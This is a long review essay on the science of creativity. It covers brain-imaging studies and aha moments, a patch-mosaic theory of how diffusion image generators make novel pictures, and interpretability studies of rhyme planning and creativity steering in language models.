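Some people become more or less creative after a brain disease or injury. In 2025 Julian Kutsche and colleagues compared such cases with 36 fMRI studies of creative tasks, with 857 participants in total. The active regions varied between studies, but the team used a standard map of connections in healthy brains and found that these regions belonged to a common circuit. Activity in this circuit tends to rise when activity falls in the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Diseases that sometimes increase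 creativity also affect the circuit.

One possible reason is that the frontal pole helps people monitor their own behaviour, so damage there might make them less likely to reject unusual ideas. If so, evaluating ideas can prevent creative ones as well as improve them. But diseases damage large areas and also change people's moods and habits. A patient who starts painting every day may have lost other interests without becoming any better at finding new ideas.

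### Dietrich's objection

The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich, who co-wrote the 2010 review that called the data on creativity and insight self-contradictory, argues that researchers have been looking for something that doesn't exist, a single creative process with its own place in the brain. People can have creative ideas while daydreaming, but also through systematic work, as Thomas Edison did when he tested one material after another for his inventions. Divergent thinking can produce dull ideas, and people can be creative while searching for one correct answer. So a test of divergent thinking does not isolate what makes an idea creative, and an average of brain scans from different kinds of creative thinking may not describe any of them.

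Beaty and colleagues partly agree, writing that creativity probably involves the whole brain and that researchers should ask how the brain thinks creatively as well as where. They could also reply that similar patterns of coordination between the networks appear when people improvise music, write poetry and make visual art. But these activities all involve remembering, imagining and keeping to a goal, as does planning a holiday. The pattern might therefore reflect ordinary processes that creative work combines, as Kronfeldner suggests, rather than a process specific to creativity.

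If Dietrich is right, creativity could still be explained mechanistically, but there may be several explanations, one for each type of creative thinking. He has proposed dividing creativity into deliberate, spontaneous and flow types. Finding a use for a brick by listing its properties may need a different explanation from having the idea while thinking about something else.

Brain studies show roughly which regions to examine to understand creative thinking, and the stimulation experiments begin to test whether those regions matter, but they don't yet describe a mechanism. Machamer and colleagues require a mechanism to include activities that lead from one stage to the next, and saying that a network "generates ideas" doesn't explain how its regions produce them. When someone thinks of balancing a shoe on their head, nobody can say which neurons represented the shoe, how their activity led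 to the thought of balance, or why that idea prevailed over using the shoe as a door stopper. The ring attractor model of the fly explains more because it specifies which neurons excite or inhibit which others, and so predicts how the bump of activity will move.

### Whether insight and creativity go together

People also get the "aha" feeling when they generate ideas, but it may or may not signal the same thing there as it does in puzzles. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, published in 2026, tested 64 students on both tasks. They solved word puzzles like those in the insight experiments. They also spent three minutes at a time listing members of categories such as fruits or green things, including as many unusual ones as they could. After each answer, they pressed a button marked "AHA!" or "Not AHA!" and rated any aha from 1 to 5.

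The average strength of an aha was 3.04 in both tasks. In the listing task, answers that came with an aha were more novel, scoring 73.7 compared with 63.3 for answers without one, on a scale where 100 meant nobody else had given the answer. Ahas were also more likely later in the three minutes and after longer pauses, when the obvious answers had run out.

So the feeling is about equally strong in the two tasks and is associated with novelty. But the researchers did not measure restructuring, which is a change in how the student saw the problem. They had told the students that an aha was an idea that seems to "pop into mind", and remembering an unusual fruit after a pause could fit that description without any restructuring. They also did not use the alternate uses task.

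In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), a hundred people solved word puzzles and did the alternate uses task, rating how strong an aha they felt with each answer. On the puzzles, the strength of a person's ahas had an average correlation of 0.59 with whether their answers were correct. On the alternate uses task, its correlation with creativity as judged by two raters was only 0.16. Stronger ahas went with a much larger increase in people's ratings of their own ideas than in the raters' scores, so the feeling led people to overrate those ideas.

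McGuinness and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. For two weeks, each had recorded their most creative idea of the day and rated it from 1 to 7, then rated it again six months later. The writers' average rating for ideas that had come with an aha fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas without an aha rose in both groups. Physicists may more often be able to check whether an idea is right, but the two groups also differed in age and sex, and only the participants rated the ideas.

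The feeling of insight is therefore a fairly good sign that someone has solved a word puzzle but a poor sign that they have had a creative idea. Explaining the feeling would not explain creativity, even if the two often occur together.

### Comparing language models with brains

Language models can also do the alternate uses task, so researchers can compare their internal activity with people's brain activity. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of 170 people from Beaty and colleagues' research. They gave about 20 models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, the same instructions and objects that the people had received. Then, as Becker and colleagues did with pictures, they tested whether objects that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activations in a model.

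Larger models matched the default mode network more closely (correlation 0.55), as did models whose ideas another language model rated as more creative (0.52). The two correlations came from different methods of summarising the activations, and each was weaker with the other method. Neither was significant when people and models named ordinary properties of objects, or in brain regions that control movement. This suggests a connection with creative thinking, but a correlation that is significant in one condition and not in another does not by itself show that the conditions differ.

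The overall match between people and models was usually about as strong for the ordinary task as for the creative one, so much of it may reflect shared knowledge of what the objects are rather than how either thinks of new uses for them. The correlations were clearest after a model had read the question but before it had written anything. They weakened once it had answered, although they remained positive among models of different sizes from a single family.

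Training also seemed to matter. After answering, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to write creatively matched brain activity from people's more creative answers but not from their less creative ones. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces had a negative match with the more creative answers. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that training models only on problems with one right answer may make them worse at producing varied ideas. However, answers counted as "more creative" if their average rating was only 2 or higher out of 5. A weaker match with the brain also does not show that a model's own ideas are less creative.

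Even a close match would not show that a model and a brain reach an idea in the same way, because two systems can represent objects similarly and then use those representations differently. It also would not show that either system uses the matching information to produce its ideas. Researchers could test whether a model does by altering the activations that match the brain and checking whether the model's ideas become less original.

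## How image generators make pictures unlike their training data

Image generators can make new pictures by combining small patches of their training images. Researchers have expressed this process as a formula that, for small generators of one type, predicts individual new pictures almost pixel by pixel. This is the most complete explanation of how a system produces something new. But the formula fits more powerful generators less well, and it explains the pictures' novelty better than their quality.

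### From noise to a picture

Generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. To train one, a program mixes each training image with noise in varying proportions:

noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The noise is a separate random number for each pixel. The image is clean when *a* is 1 and only noise is left when *a* is 0. A neural network receives the noisy image and learns to estimate the noise in it.

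From this estimate, the program can calculate the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the probability of the noisy image. If the training images are faces, following the score makes the noisy image slightly more like a noisy face. The two quantities are closely related:

score = −(expected noise) / √(1 − *a*)

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the score, while *a* rises from 0 to 1. In the easiest version to study, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise always produces the same picture.

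### Why a perfect model would only copy

A network that learned the score perfectly could never make a new picture. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why by writing out the ideal score for a finite set of training images *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. For a noisy image *y*, it is

score = Σ *w*ᵢ(√*a* *x*ᵢ − *y*) / (1 − *a*)

Each term pulls *y* towards one training image, dimmed by the factor √*a*. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability that *y* is a noisy version of that image. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to

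exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2(1 − *a*))

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between *y* and the dimmed training image.

Suppose there are only two training images, each with 2 × 2 pixels. One is all white, with every pixel at +1, and the other is all black, with every pixel at −1. When *a* reaches 0.5, the pixels of the noisy image are 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. Together they are closer to white, so the white image has a weight of 91% and all four pixels are pulled towards white. As they move, the white image's weight grows, which strengthens the pull. The result is an all-white picture. Different noise could produce an all-black picture, but no other result is possible. With thousands of photographs, the same feedback produces a copy of one of them.

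Diffusion models sometimes copy their training images, but they also produce many pictures that are far from any of them. These new pictures must come from a failure to learn the ideal score. That failure alone does not explain why the pictures are sensible instead of a mess.

### Patches from different images

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. This design restricts the output at each pixel to depend only on a patch of the image around that pixel, which is called locality. It also means that shifting the input must shift the output by the same amount, which is called equivariance.

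Kamb and Ganguli worked out which score comes closest to the ideal one under these two restrictions. It has the same form as before, but with patches in place of whole images:

score at a pixel = Σ *w*ₚ(√*a* *c*ₚ − *y*) / (1 − *a*)

The sum runs over every patch, at every position, in every training image. Here *y* is the pixel's current value, *c*ₚ is the value at the centre of patch *p*, and *w*ₚ is the probability that the pixel and its surroundings are a noisy version of that patch.

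Each pixel now has its own weights, so different parts of a picture can end up matching patches from different training images. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose a patch is a single pixel. For the pixel at 0.9, white has a weight of 93%, but for the pixel at −0.3, black has a weight of 70%. The four pixels become white, black, white and black, which matches neither training image. Since each pixel can end up black or white, 2⁴ = 16 pictures are possible, and 14 are new.

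One-pixel patches allow every arrangement of black and white, and larger patches allow fewer. Kamb and Ganguli's own example uses larger images and 3 × 3-pixel patches, so every pixel in a finished picture must match the majority colour of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. This rules out isolated dots, but the number of possible pictures still grows exponentially with the size of the image.

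They also proved a general version of this rule. If the process converges, each pixel in the finished picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic, although the patches overlap.

A model with equivariance alone could produce only shifted copies of whole training images, while one with locality alone could mix patches from different images but would have to keep each patch in its original position. Most real networks are local but only partly equivariant, because engineers surround each image with zeros, which mark the border. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the formula for these networks so that patches at the border match only training patches from the same part of the border.

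### Predicting individual pictures

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained two types of convolutional network, ResNets and UNets, on four standard sets of small images. They gave the same starting noise to a network and to the formula, then compared the finished pictures, using 100 samples for each combination. They measured the match by *r*², which is 1 if the formula accounts for all the variation in the network's pixels. The ResNets fitted best, with these median results:

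| Training images | Patch formula | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The medians for the UNets were between 0.89 and 0.93. On faces, the formula with locality alone matched the UNet better than the formula with both restrictions (0.90 against 0.85). Kamb and Ganguli suggest this is because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs, and a UNet can use enough of the image to determine each pixel's position.

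The formula does not specify the patch size, so for each step Kamb and Ganguli chose the size that best matched the trained network's estimates of the noise. The best patches were large at first and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end. The predictions therefore depend partly on the networks whose output they are meant to predict. But the researchers used the same series of sizes for every picture, so this calibration could not have supplied the content of any particular picture.

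The formula also predicts mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. This is strong evidence for the theory, because a formula that merely described good pictures of clothes would not put a third leg in the same place. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so a leg can form regardless of how many others there are. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), early AI pictures of people with extra fingers reminded Kamb of how embryos develop, in which cells respond to signals from their neighbours.

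This theory explains how a particular new picture is made, as well as how image generators make new pictures in general. A researcher who has the starting noise, the training images and the patch sizes can calculate the new picture and find the training patch that each pixel matches, but nobody can do anything similar for Royen's proof.

However, the formula does not show how the network's parts carry out the process. It compares the noisy image with every patch in the training set, which a trained network can't literally do because it stores weights rather than images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the formula from the two restrictions and did not look for circuits that approximate it. In Marr's terms, they explain very well what the network computes and why, but they say much less about its algorithm.

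The particular training images may also matter less than the formula implies. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, trained networks on two sets of images with no image in common. Early in training, networks trained on either set turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures. So although a researcher can match a pixel to a patch in one photograph, the network would probably have produced much the same picture without that photograph, as long as others contained similar patches.

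### Generators with attention

Many diffusion models also use attention, which breaks the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image influence one another directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with an attention-equipped UNet trained on CIFAR10, the median *r*² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the ideal score. In the largest group of cases, the network's picture resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a more recognisable object, perhaps because attention had organised the patches into one.

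*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) is a first step towards a theory that includes attention. In its simplified model, each patch is pulled towards both a similar patch in the training data and a related patch elsewhere in the same picture. The second pull should make distant parts of the picture consistent with each other.

They tested this with 2,048 tiny images made of four coloured blocks. The colours came in pairs, which stayed the same throughout an image but varied between images. If red went with green in one block, for example, it could not go with blue in another. Random combinations of blocks followed this rule 5.38% of the time. A convolutional network did little better, at 10.88%, but adding one layer of attention raised the figure to 64.03%. Attention greatly improved consistency, though more than a third of the pictures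 still broke a simple rule.

Hunt and colleagues found that patch formulas also predict the output of more powerful networks early in training. For UNets with attention and for diffusion transformers, the median *r*² reached about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. These networks seem to learn local patterns first and then something the formula does not include. All the tests used small images, so they do not show how well a patch formula would predict the output of a large commercial generator.

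### How much a patch reveals

Hunt and colleagues also explain when a model with restricted information will copy. Picking out one image from 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If a noisy patch carries more information than this about which training image it came from, the formula settles on a single image at that pixel. If it carries less, several images continue to influence the result. In general, a model of this type copies when

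information in the patch > log(number of training images)

A patch reveals more when it is larger or less noisy, so patches must shrink as the noise fades if the model is to avoid copying. Kamb and Ganguli had observed this shrinking but could not predict it. Hunt and colleagues found that both their formula and networks early in training use about as much information as they can without copying. This partly explains patch size, the one quantity that Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate.

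Small patches can still produce structure over longer distances, because neighbouring patches overlap and the process has many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, describe how this happens early on, when the picture is still mostly noise. Correlations between pixels spread outwards in the same way as heat. If *r* is the distance between two pixels, the strength of their correlation depends only on

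*r*² / *a*

so *a* has to grow fourfold for correlations to reach twice as far. Later, each part of the picture moves towards its nearest training patch, with little further exchange between distant parts. The change from one stage to the other is gradual. Networks trained on all-black and all-white images and on handwritten digits followed the predicted pattern early in the process, though the fit for digits was imperfect at long distances.

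Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the theory to images whose pixels can take only a few values. Here noise does not shift a pixel's value slightly. Each pixel instead keeps its value with probability α and otherwise receives a random one of the *K* possible values. The weight of a training patch then depends on how many of its pixels differ from the noisy patch, and each difference divides the weight by

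1 + α*K* / (1 − α)

If there are two possible values and α is 0.5, each difference divides a patch's weight by 3. When α reaches 0.9, each difference divides the weight by 19, so the closest patches soon dominate.

Bechara and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks' predictions for individual pixels. For digits with two possible pixel values and 5 × 5 patches, the two agreed on the most likely value 99.1% of the time. For CIFAR10 images with eight possible values, agreement fell from 92.2% with 3 × 3 patches to 82.5% with 7 × 7 patches. The number of possible patches grows so fast with patch size that the training images contain only a tiny fraction of them, and the network fills in the rest in ways the formula does not describe.

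The theory is weaker for masked diffusion, which hides pixels instead of changing them. The exact formula uses only training patches that match every visible pixel, so it gives no prediction when there are none, while trained networks still give one. Bechara and colleagues could often imitate the networks' predictions by also counting patches that match imperfectly, but they had to set the penalty for each mismatch by fitting it to the network instead of deriving it.

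### Why models fail to learn the ideal score

Researchers disagree about whether a network's design is what stops it from copying its training images. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality, the network's reliance on nearby pixels, comes from the training images. In most photographs, nearby pixels have similar values, so a pixel's neighbours are the best guide to what it looked like before noise was added. The researchers found similar locality in the best possible linear method for removing noise, which has no convolutional design. On specialised sets of images, pixels influenced one another in very different patterns. They used these patterns to build a formula that matched a trained network's scores better than earlier formulas did.

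This would help explain why networks with different designs often turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reproduces networks' behaviour by combining local estimates. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) show that these patch theories are versions of one general formula. They improved the formula's match with trained networks by letting a pixel's influence fade gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of a patch, which suggests that sharp-edged patches are a simplification.

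Another possibility is that training usually stops before a network memorises its images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained UNets on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. The networks made good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copying began only after about 300 steps per photograph, which would be 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points, a network makes new faces even though it could memorise the photographs with more training. This is a problem for any explanation based only on the network's design, because the same network can make copies later in training.

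*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) attributes new pictures to a different bias in the generators, toward wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in an image.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested how much a network's details matter by training several UNets on the same 1,000 faces and starting them from the same noise. A standard UNet, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, made new and fairly realistic faces. Shrinking the image four times widened the area that influences each pixel, and the network mostly copied its training images. Shrinking it only twice narrowed that area, and the faces were badly distorted.

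These results support Kamb and Ganguli's view that patch size matters, because Levine and Weiss changed it directly and the pictures changed as the theory would suggest. But reducing the number of units in each layer blurred the faces even though the area influencing each pixel stayed the same. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality nor image statistics are enough, and that a network makes good new pictures only if its design suits the images it learns from.

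Most of these explanations are compatible. Local patterns may be the most useful to learn from these images, a convolutional design may make them easier to learn, and limited training may prevent the network from learning much beyond them. The evidence that small networks combine local patches is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why they do.

### Whether this is creativity

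The patch theory explains new pictures as the result of combination, the first of Boden's three ways of reaching a new idea. Like the Game of Life, it counts against Hausman's argument, because one can use its formula to derive pictures that are not among the training images.

Value is harder to explain. Kamb and Ganguli say in a talk abstract, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, that new combinations make sense when they keep to the implicit rules of the training images. The patch formula enforces only rules that apply within a patch. That may be enough for fur or fabric, where a picture looks right if each part fits its neighbours. It is not enough for trousers, which need exactly two legs, or for a written word, which needs the right letters in the right order, so the formula explains why pictures of these fail.

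A picture can follow every rule and still be worthless. The 14 new pictures in the 2 × 2 example are consistent with their one-pixel patches, but few people would call them creative. The process resembles blind variation and selective retention, with noise supplying the variation and the training patches determining what is kept. But the only test is resemblance to existing images, so the process does not select for originality or beauty. When a person generates fifty pictures and keeps one, that choice is not part of the mechanism the theory describes.

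Benjamin Hoover, a machine learning researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine, thinks human creativity may not be very different, because people also assemble things from what they have experienced. The comparison is plausible but too general to identify a shared mechanism. Kekulé's ring combined a familiar shape with a chemical problem, and he had to judge whether it fitted everything chemists knew about benzene, which is a much wider test than whether neighbouring parts of an image agree.

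Giulio Biroli, a physicist who worked with Bonnaire on the study of training time, told the magazine that Kamb and Ganguli's theory is "a very important part of the story" but not all of it. The theory does not explain how language models produce new text, since they do not rely on locality and equivariance in this way. A poem can depend on agreement between words many lines apart, so one assembled from short phrases would often fail in the same way as the three-legged trousers.

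## Rhyme planning and creative writing inside language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts a line and then write towards it. In 2026, four teams looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. Many of those models carry the rhyme forward from the first line, but there is little evidence that they shape a whole line around it. Other researchers have made models' answers more original by altering their activations or weights, but this work reveals less about how an original idea forms.

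### A carrot and a rabbit

A model could write a line without preparing for the rhyme and then find a word that fits at the end, which Lindsey and colleagues call improvisation. Or it could plan, by choosing the word first and writing a line that leads to it.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In an attribution graph, important parts of the path leading to "rabbit" ran through the line break, a separate token that Haiku processed before writing any of the second line, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. At that token, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

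To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The swap changed the last word only when they made it at the line-break token.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active just before a comparison. A comparison leads more easily to an animal than to "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

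They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the time the new line ended with the injected word. One poem's first line ended in "light", which Haiku had originally rhymed with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. A planned word can therefore determine how a line ends even when it breaks the rhyme.

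These interventions are strong evidence that Haiku uses the features and that they affect the whole line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. Haiku's weights are also private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model.

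### What counts as a plan

Two 2026 papers, Maar, Paperno and colleagues' *What's the Plan?* and Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word, or of a property such as its rhyme, helps produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the preceding words so that they lead up to the planned one.

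Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so there is no evidence that it worked backwards from Austin. Haiku's switch from a comparison to "a powerful habit" is evidence of backward planning, because the words in the middle changed with the ending.

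### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They avoided transcoders, which are expensive to train, and used steering instead. They collected first lines that ended in ten different rhymes, 105 for each. To turn a rhyme with "brick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they calculated

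steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ain" lines − average activations for "-ick" lines)

and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. All but a few of the weakest models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one couplet, a house of reddish brick "stood for years, enduring every trick". After steering, the favoured ending was "sun and rain".

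A change in the final word is weak evidence of planning, because steering at "brick" might make the model treat the first line as if it ended in "pain". A model that improvises would then produce the new rhyme too. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the rest of the second line had also changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. For instance, "rain" is a likely ending for "And stood for years, enduring sun and" even without a rhyme to match. In all 23 models, the word supplied belonged to the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

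This supports backward planning, but possibly only over a short distance, because "sun and" makes "rain" likely and a model could choose those words near the end of the line. In the instruction-trained version of Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect. Giving just these heads the activations they had under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly influenced word choice near the end of the second line.

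The researchers found a simpler form of backward planning when models answered questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. This happened in all 23 models, although the attention heads responsible seemed to differ from those in poetry.

### Planning ahead for "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both parts of planning in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They began with unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The model can only know to choose "an" rather than "a" if it has already represented the job.

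The two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better when the answer was "an", but only the largest got more than 80% of these cases right. Its attribution graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features promoting "an". Removing the features for the planned word made correct answers less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped models that had failed, including the mid-sized ones. Strengthening random features did not help. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

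Rhyming requires a model to plan further ahead. The researchers gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to complete, all written by another model so that the Qwen-3 models could not recall famous couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

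The attribution graph for "laid" differed from Haiku's. The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Partway through that line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the "-ayed" sound into the second line and eventually led to "laid".

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a different rhyme and let them write a new second line. They then removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again as it completed each line. If the new line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the new line than from the original, but it was about equally likely to do so from either. The larger models showed hints of planning for short phrases,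 such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one from the 23 models. Maar and colleagues removed every other cue to the rhyme, so their test could detect even a little preparation in the line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have been enough to produce the rhyme whatever the line said. Their test could therefore miss a small amount of backward planning that the other would detect.

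Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still supplies the correct "an" before the next prediction. A model that learns from rewards for its own writing has to continue from its mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

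### Where a model stores a rhyme and where it uses it

In Haiku, the plan took effect at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same effect in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from the activations at each token. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone did.

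They then tested whether the models used this information, with a method called activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and copied the activations at one token from the second run into the first. If the model used the activations at that token to choose its rhyme, it should now rhyme with "fear". When they copied the activations at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in these shares of 100 completions:

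| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. In single-layer patching experiments, changing the activations at the line's last word redirected the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30 this stopped working and patching the line break began to work, because the model had by then copied the rhyme information there. Patching the line break had the most effect at layer 33, redirecting 63% of rhymes. Five attention heads did most of the copying, and changing only their outputs redirected 57% of rhymes.

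The other large models also had information about the rhyme at the line break, but changing it made almost no difference. Attention may copy information from the previous word to the line break without any later step using it. Patching, like steering, may overstate how much Gemma-3 27B normally relies on this information. The estimates also rest on only five pairs of lines, and the peak in Gemma-3 27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

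Even in Gemma-3 27B, the experiment shows that information about the rhyming sound at the line break influences the rhyme, but not that the model has already chosen a word. A model that has stored "rhymes with fear" may still select "near" or "appear" only at the end of the line. The evidence from Haiku goes further, because features for particular words were active at the line break and changing them altered the sentence.

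### No plan at the line break in small models

The most thorough negative result comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), in which Éric Jacopin tried to repeat the Haiku swap on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using transcoders published by other groups. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyme word, the swap worked at the last token or, in one case, the token before it, and never at a line break.

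Such prompts leave the models no line to compose, so Jacopin also stopped the poem at the line break and had them write the whole next line, producing 8,640 lines in total. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the model began the new line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the town, she went about". The lines then continued normally, and their endings did not reliably change to rhyme with "around".

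In Haiku, injecting "green" had produced a line ending in that word. The features that Jacopin injected seem to make the model write a word immediately rather than represent a word that comes later. Jacopin could not build attribution graphs for these transcoders, and so chose features by the words they most directly promote. This method may have missed any features that represent a plan.

To address this objection, Jacopin ran a test that needs no transcoder. He took pairs of poems whose text up to the line break differed only in the last word, and copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote 1,260 lines, and 11 of them took on the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the intervention. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 1.4%. The activations at the line break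 differed between the poems, so they contained some information about the previous word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin concludes that the Haiku result was "not recovered" in these models, rather than refuted. The models might be too small, they might plan in a form his tools could not detect, or they might improvise. The patching result makes an undetected plan less likely for Gemma 2 2B, but he could not run that test on the other models.

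### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with as few as 1 billion weights, while Jacopin finds none at the line break in models of a similar size. Both findings can be right, because the small models in Maar's study responded to steering at the last word of the first line. A model can attend to that word when it generates the rhyme, without storing a plan at the line break.

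Model size also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size within one family, and in Gemma-3 the line break became important only at 27 billion weights. Yet Llama-3.1 70B did not use the line break, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B at that position. Some aspect of how Google designed or trained the Gemma models may lead them to use the line break, but nobody has identified it.

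Differences in tools explain less, because Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering and again found that Gemma-3 27B used the line break while the largest Qwen and Llama models did not. However, none of the four teams' main experiments closely reproduced the work of Lindsey and colleagues, who traced a specific planned word to the line break and then changed how the model built the sentence. For models other than Haiku, there is therefore good evidence that they carry a rhyme forward and sometimes prepare for it a few words ahead, but much weaker evidence that they choose a particular word before the line begins.

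### Steering towards originality

Researchers have also looked for what makes a model's writing creative in general. In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024) ran Llama3-8B on 500 story prompts and on dull versions of them written by another model. They subtracted the average activations for the dull prompts from those for the originals and called the result a creativity direction. When they added this direction to Llama3-8B's activations as it wrote, one human annotator and a larger model usually judged the steered story more creative, with agreement above 70%.

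But the direction may represent something other than creativity, such as eventfulness. In one original prompt, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo, while in the dull version it delivers the cargo without incident. A more eventful story may seem more creative to a reader without containing a more original idea. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their direction is closely tied to the usual subjects of creative writing.

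Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, altered the weights instead. They gave models contrasting instructions, such as "Be weird" and "Be precise", and calculated how important each weight was for each set:

importance = size of the weight × size of its input, added up over all tokens

They selected weights that ranked near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others, and increased them all by the same percentage. They tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

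One test asks for ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. Each unaltered model's ten most common words made up about a quarter of its answers. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were common in all three model families. The alteration cut the share of the ten most common words by 10 percentage points and raised scores by up to 14 percentile points on a scale based on people's results. However, the researchers had used this same test to choose the best of many settings, so the scores probably overstate the benefit.

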